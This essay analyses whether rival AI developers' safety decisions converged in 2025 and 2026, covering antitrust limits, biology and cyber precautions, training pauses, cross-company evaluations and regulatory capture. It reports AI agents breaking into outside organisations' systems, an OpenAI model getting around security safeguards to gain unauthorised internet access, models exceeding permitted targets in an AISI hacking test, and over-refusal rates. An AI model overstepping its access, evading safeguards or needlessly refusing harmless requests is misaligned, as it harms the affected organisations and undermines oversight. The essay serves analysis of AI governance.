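The companies can't simply settle such disagreements by agreeing on what to release, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell. If two companies agreed to hold back new models for six months, customers would lose a choice that competition might have given them, and a good motive would not automatically make the agreement lawful.

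Sharing information about a danger is easier to defend under antitrust law than coordinating business decisions. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that the same reasoning could cover much cooperation on AI safety, such as sharing reports of incidents, weaknesses in models and defences against misuse. Discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of development are closer to the decisions on which rivals are supposed to compete. An agreement between companies to slow down carries more legal risk than one company's decision to do so.

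In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use the combination to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance, which could reassure companies about how the government would act but wouldn't stop private parties from suing.

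Safety teams at two AI developers can read the same papers and, with some care, exchange evidence about a danger. But their lawyers have good reason to keep them from discussing when either company will release its next model. The companies can still reach the same decision separately, since American courts don't normally treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of an unlawful agreement.

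## What AI developers decided on similar evidence in 2025 and 2026

Between May and August 2025, three rival developers had to decide how to treat models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their tests hadn't settled whether the models could, but all three added protections within ten weeks.

### Precaution over biology

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse than it had used for any earlier model. It didn't claim that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it decided that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic had asked small groups of people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The groups were so small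 that both averages were uncertain by about 13 points either way. On the same day Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, with only its ordinary protections.

Eight weeks later OpenAI gave its "High" rating to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. Google followed with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an "early warning" level. Google sets that level below its real threshold to leave time to prepare.

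| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Evidence | Small trial with volunteers, and tests of knowledge and planning | Tests of knowledge and planning, and trials by experts | Question sets, some of them marked by experts |
| Wording | Could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold | Treated as "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence | Early warning level reached |
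| Safeguards | Filters on weapons-related answers, tighter security against theft | Two layers of automated monitoring, action against suspicious accounts | Extra protections against misuse |
| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

Both companies had anticipated the problem, though OpenAI did have time to copy Anthropic. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger protections. The next day, in its system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Neither warning could easily have been a response to the other, so the companies had probably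 reached similar estimates separately.

The practice of acting on an unresolved doubt is more likely to have spread by example. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI's staff could read that rule and had seen Anthropic apply it in May. They could also have arrived at the practice themselves, since precaution is a well-known idea.

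Even the similar estimates aren't clear evidence of shared training, because the companies had much of the same kind of evidence. Their models were improving at about the same rate, and both companies used a virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit. The decision also had fairly minor drawbacks, since all three companies released their models and the new filters affected only a narrow range of questions. Even teams with quite different estimates of the danger may choose a precaution with such minor drawbacks.

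### Cyber capability in 2026

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical", the top level. It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

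Anthropic's framework has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Yet in April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

The two companies' written policies differed more than their conduct here, the opposite of what Meyer and Rowan would predict. OpenAI used a formal rating and Anthropic did not, but both limited their strongest cyber tools to a few trusted users. Anthropic may have copied OpenAI, which had started a scheme for vetted users in February, two months before Mythos Preview. The nature of the danger could also explain the shared approach, because a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once somebody fixes it.

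Shared professional training is also a plausible explanation. Computer security specialists have long customarily told a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Specialists at both companies would know this custom, and limited release applies much the same idea to a model that finds flaws. If this explanation is right, the shared doctrine came from the security profession and is older than the AI safety community.

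### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents. The disclosure dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Disclosed | What it then held back |
|---|---|---|
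| OpenAI | 21 July | Some training for two weeks, announced 18 August |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Some training of unreleased models for several weeks, announced 31 August |
| Meta | 5 August | The launch of a Muse model, reported in mid-September |
| Google | 18 September | No pause listed by KTVU |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, though it may not have been the second to pause. If Anthropic stopped for three weeks and had resumed by 31 August, its pause began by 10 August, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it was suspending some internal work on Astra, so Anthropic could have known about this.

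Google disclosed its incidents, which dated from May, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Meta held back a model, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He apparently saw Meta's restraint as a reason not to require it of every company.

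How far the four companies agreed depends on what counts as the same decision. The counts here assume that Google held nothing back. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and the other two did not, so 2 of the 6 possible pairs agree on pausing. Three of the four held something back for safety, so 3 of the 6 pairs agree on that. Neither count suggests that similar incidents led all four companies to the same decision. The incidents also differed in seriousness, so the companies may not have had equal reason to act.

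OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later that month, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. This evidence came from OpenAI's own systems. A rival that carried on training might have judged the incident the same way but had no similar incident of its own to respond to.

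### Nine hours in September

Between these two pauses, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

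All four may have believed this already, but they didn't say so independently. The other three were publicly responding to Amodei, and the later ones could also see who had already agreed. The essay acted much like a focal point, and agreeing with it required little of them. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show that they meant the same thing by "slow" or by outside oversight.

In a more definite promise, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman openly followed, calling it a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Carrying out the promise has been harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed what the companies had done but thought they had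 stopped short of full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Practices may also spread through recruitment. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that once a few candidates have done this, rivals almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies alike even when their existing employees trained in different places. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei also has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that others follow.

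### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training a model of that generation, and needed time to meet them. He added that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

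Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the delay to move more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

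UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, and that these would make up some of the lost time. Amodei still called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, whom he put 6 to 12 months behind. He said the delay would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January.

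This pause is the most interesting one for the question of judgement because no incident prompted it. After a break-in, almost any company would feel some pressure to stop. In November Anthropic acted on what it expected from a model it hadn't trained yet. It did have new evidence from METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data a few weeks earlier and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Since METR's estimate was about Anthropic, a rival that didn't delay may simply have had different information.

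### Two proposals on one day

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Both companies wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond certain levels of capability, but they differed on most of what would follow from that.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
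| Who sets the limits | Legislation, with a regulator to fix the thresholds | Standards shared by developers, with no stated role for government |
| What the limits apply to | Training, internal use and release | How far AI goes beyond human intelligence |
| Measure of capability | Left to the regulator | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
| Early requirements | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators | Evidence that people can still monitor the model |
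| AI that improves its successor | At first, a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for this work | No separate rule |
| Enforcement | The regulator could block training or release | Not specified |
| The company's own first step | Six-week delay, and a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Publishing its perplexity figures |

It is doubtful that OpenAI's essay was a reply, despite its timing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had presented the idea of measuring capability by perplexity on 22 November. In addition, 30 November was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure in his essay as a step towards a common yardstick, so Anthropic had evidently been following OpenAI's work too.

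*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. If a passage has N tokens and the model gave each correct token a probability p before seeing it, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

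Pachocki has acknowledged that developers' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, 2⁻³⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other splits it into 150, its model's perplexity is 2², or 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on a test passage that neither model had seen in training. Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A common threshold would have little meaning until the companies had settled these points, even if their staff had similar training.

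OpenAI also wrote in its essay that it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Evidently, OpenAI's leaders can't predict what their rivals would do reliably enough to act on their predictions, despite shared reading and former colleagues at Anthropic. But OpenAI was also arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to stress the uncertainty.

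Amodei had been moving towards legislation for some time. Business Standard reports that by June, when he set out his views in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he no longer thought voluntary commitments and transparency were enough for some risks. OpenAI's leaders had also called for inspections and international oversight as early as 2023, so the absence of government from their November essay doesn't prove that they oppose regulation.

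### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics attribute leading companies' agreement that AI needs strict rules to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. On 12 September 2026 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manoeuvre.

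In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state rules. In his November essay Amodei argued that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Established companies that only wanted to limit regulation would presumably prefer one national rule and protection from liability. But strict tests and audits could still be easier for large companies to afford than for small ones.

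Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when critics called this hype or regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different defence, arguing that real capture tends to happen slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public is wary of the industry.

Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, because the company adopted it without waiting for a law. But it doesn't refute him, since a company might accept a short delay if it expected to gain more from the rules it was asking for. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for further development is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants legislators to start with. If Sacks's charge is even partly right, companies could support the same policy for commercial reasons while their safety staff disagreed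 about the danger.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested the same six models. Both companies switched off some external filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

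Anthropic and OpenAI tested the same models in different ways. Anthropic mainly used an AI "auditor" that held thousands of long simulated conversations with each model. Another AI then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether models kept secrets they were instructed to protect, resisted attempts to bypass their safety training, and made up facts.

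Anthropic and OpenAI both thought well of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their findings on refusals seem to conflict because they used "refusal" for different things. Anthropic counted unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and o3 had the highest rate of any model, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI, in its tests of made-up facts, counted questions that a model declined to answer, often because it was unsure. The Claude models declined far more often than o3, up to 70% of the time.

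The results on dangerous requests varied too. OpenAI found the Claude models weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, though errors by its automatic grader caused part of the difference in one scenario. In Anthropic's main misuse tests, Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, while o4-mini did worse on many measures. When Anthropic tried a second auditor, o3 lost its advantage over the Claude models, so the ranking depended on the test even within one company.

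Anthropic's team knew its own models much better and had built its testing tools for them. OpenAI's models had to use tools through an unfamiliar text format, and o3 and GPT-4o made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. For reasons like these, neither company was trying to compare the models precisely. They wanted to find problems that one team alone might miss, and testing differently helps with that.

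The exercise can't show whether the two safety teams judge alike. Both knew whose models they were testing, and they exchanged results before publishing, so their final interpretations weren't independent. Neither had to say whether it would have released the other's model, or with what safeguards. A test of agreement would have to give both teams the same results with the developer's name removed.

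### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI safety institutes have also tested models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran two joint exercises, whose results were published in mid-2025. In one, participants gave two models the same kinds of harmful request in ten languages and compared human judgements of the answers with an AI judge's. In the other, they tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants worked from a common plan, so their tests had more in common than the two companies' tests of each other. But they divided the languages and tasks among themselves and discussed the methods as they went. They aimed to improve the tests and had no product to release or withhold.

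A single institute can also test several developers' models under the same conditions. In an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models from OpenAI and another developer a hacking exercise in simulated networks. In some cases the models went outside the permitted targets. OpenAI reported that two of these 19 cases involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved the second developer's models. The two counts can't be compared without knowing how many attempts each developer's models made.

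Such tests could give rival safety teams comparable evidence about their own models, but each team would still be deciding about a different model, with different safeguards and results.

### Which explanations fit

Public alarm grew in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity, and the American midterm elections were less than two months away. This pressure may well have encouraged the endorsements of 12 September, but it came too late to cause the pauses in August. The pauses followed heavy publicity about the July incidents, so a different kind of public pressure may still have contributed to them.

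The law barely regulated most of these choices. California had not yet passed its law on frontier AI when Anthropic and OpenAI made their biology decisions in 2025, and the European Union's duties for the largest models began in August of that year. Both companies could foresee the European rules and may have prepared for them. By 2026 California required large developers to report serious incidents, which may partly explain some disclosures. But Business Standard points out that existing laws don't limit how quickly models improve, so a legal duty can't be the main reason companies stopped training.

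The companies' commercial positions explain their differences better than their similarities. OpenAI described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". Altman had said the company wouldn't go public in 2026, partly because safety work was easier to do as a private company. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before it announced its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the news as a disaster, although one day's price can move for many reasons. The two companies were in quite different financial positions, but both were willing to stop for a while. A developer that is behind may have another motive to praise a slowdown, because a pause by the leaders would give it time to catch up.

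Common evidence explains much of the similarity between the companies' decisions. In early 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic saw their models approaching the point where they might help a novice, and in July 2026 both found that their agents had attacked real organisations. Once one company had disclosed such a problem, others had reason to search their own records. But Google responded differently from OpenAI and Anthropic to similar evidence.

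If shared training makes organisations judge alike, the companies with the most people in common should act most alike. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this, since former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic and both companies paused training in August. But they also watch each other closely and had the most publicised incidents, so imitation or similar evidence would explain the pauses equally well. Google DeepMind is a problem for the theory, because its researchers teach in the same fellowship as researchers from the other two and belong to much the same research community, yet it appears to have carried on training. If it did, either its evidence was weaker or shared training didn't outweigh the differences between employers.

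Shared training may have had a larger effect at an earlier stage. People from the same community helped persuade all these companies to test for biological weapons risks. A company that had never run such tests would have had no ambiguous result to be cautious about. Comparing the companies' decisions wouldn't reveal this influence, because it would already have determined which questions they all asked.

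### What staff advised and what executives decided

Companies or their leaders made almost all the decisions on record. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, and Altman and Brockman wrote OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI's essay gives the purpose and cost of the September pause but not what the company's safety staff had recommended. The system cards of 2025 explain why each company added protections but don't report whether anyone on its safety team had argued for more or fewer.

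GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Staff and executives seem to have ended up agreeing, though it isn't clear from the report how many researchers objected or exactly what they asked for.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, accused both Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. His case shows why the companies' decisions are a poor guide to what their safety teams think, though he is one person and people who resign in protest are not typical. If both teams had asked for a three-month delay and only one chief executive had agreed, one company would have paused and the other would not, even though the teams had judged the danger the same way.
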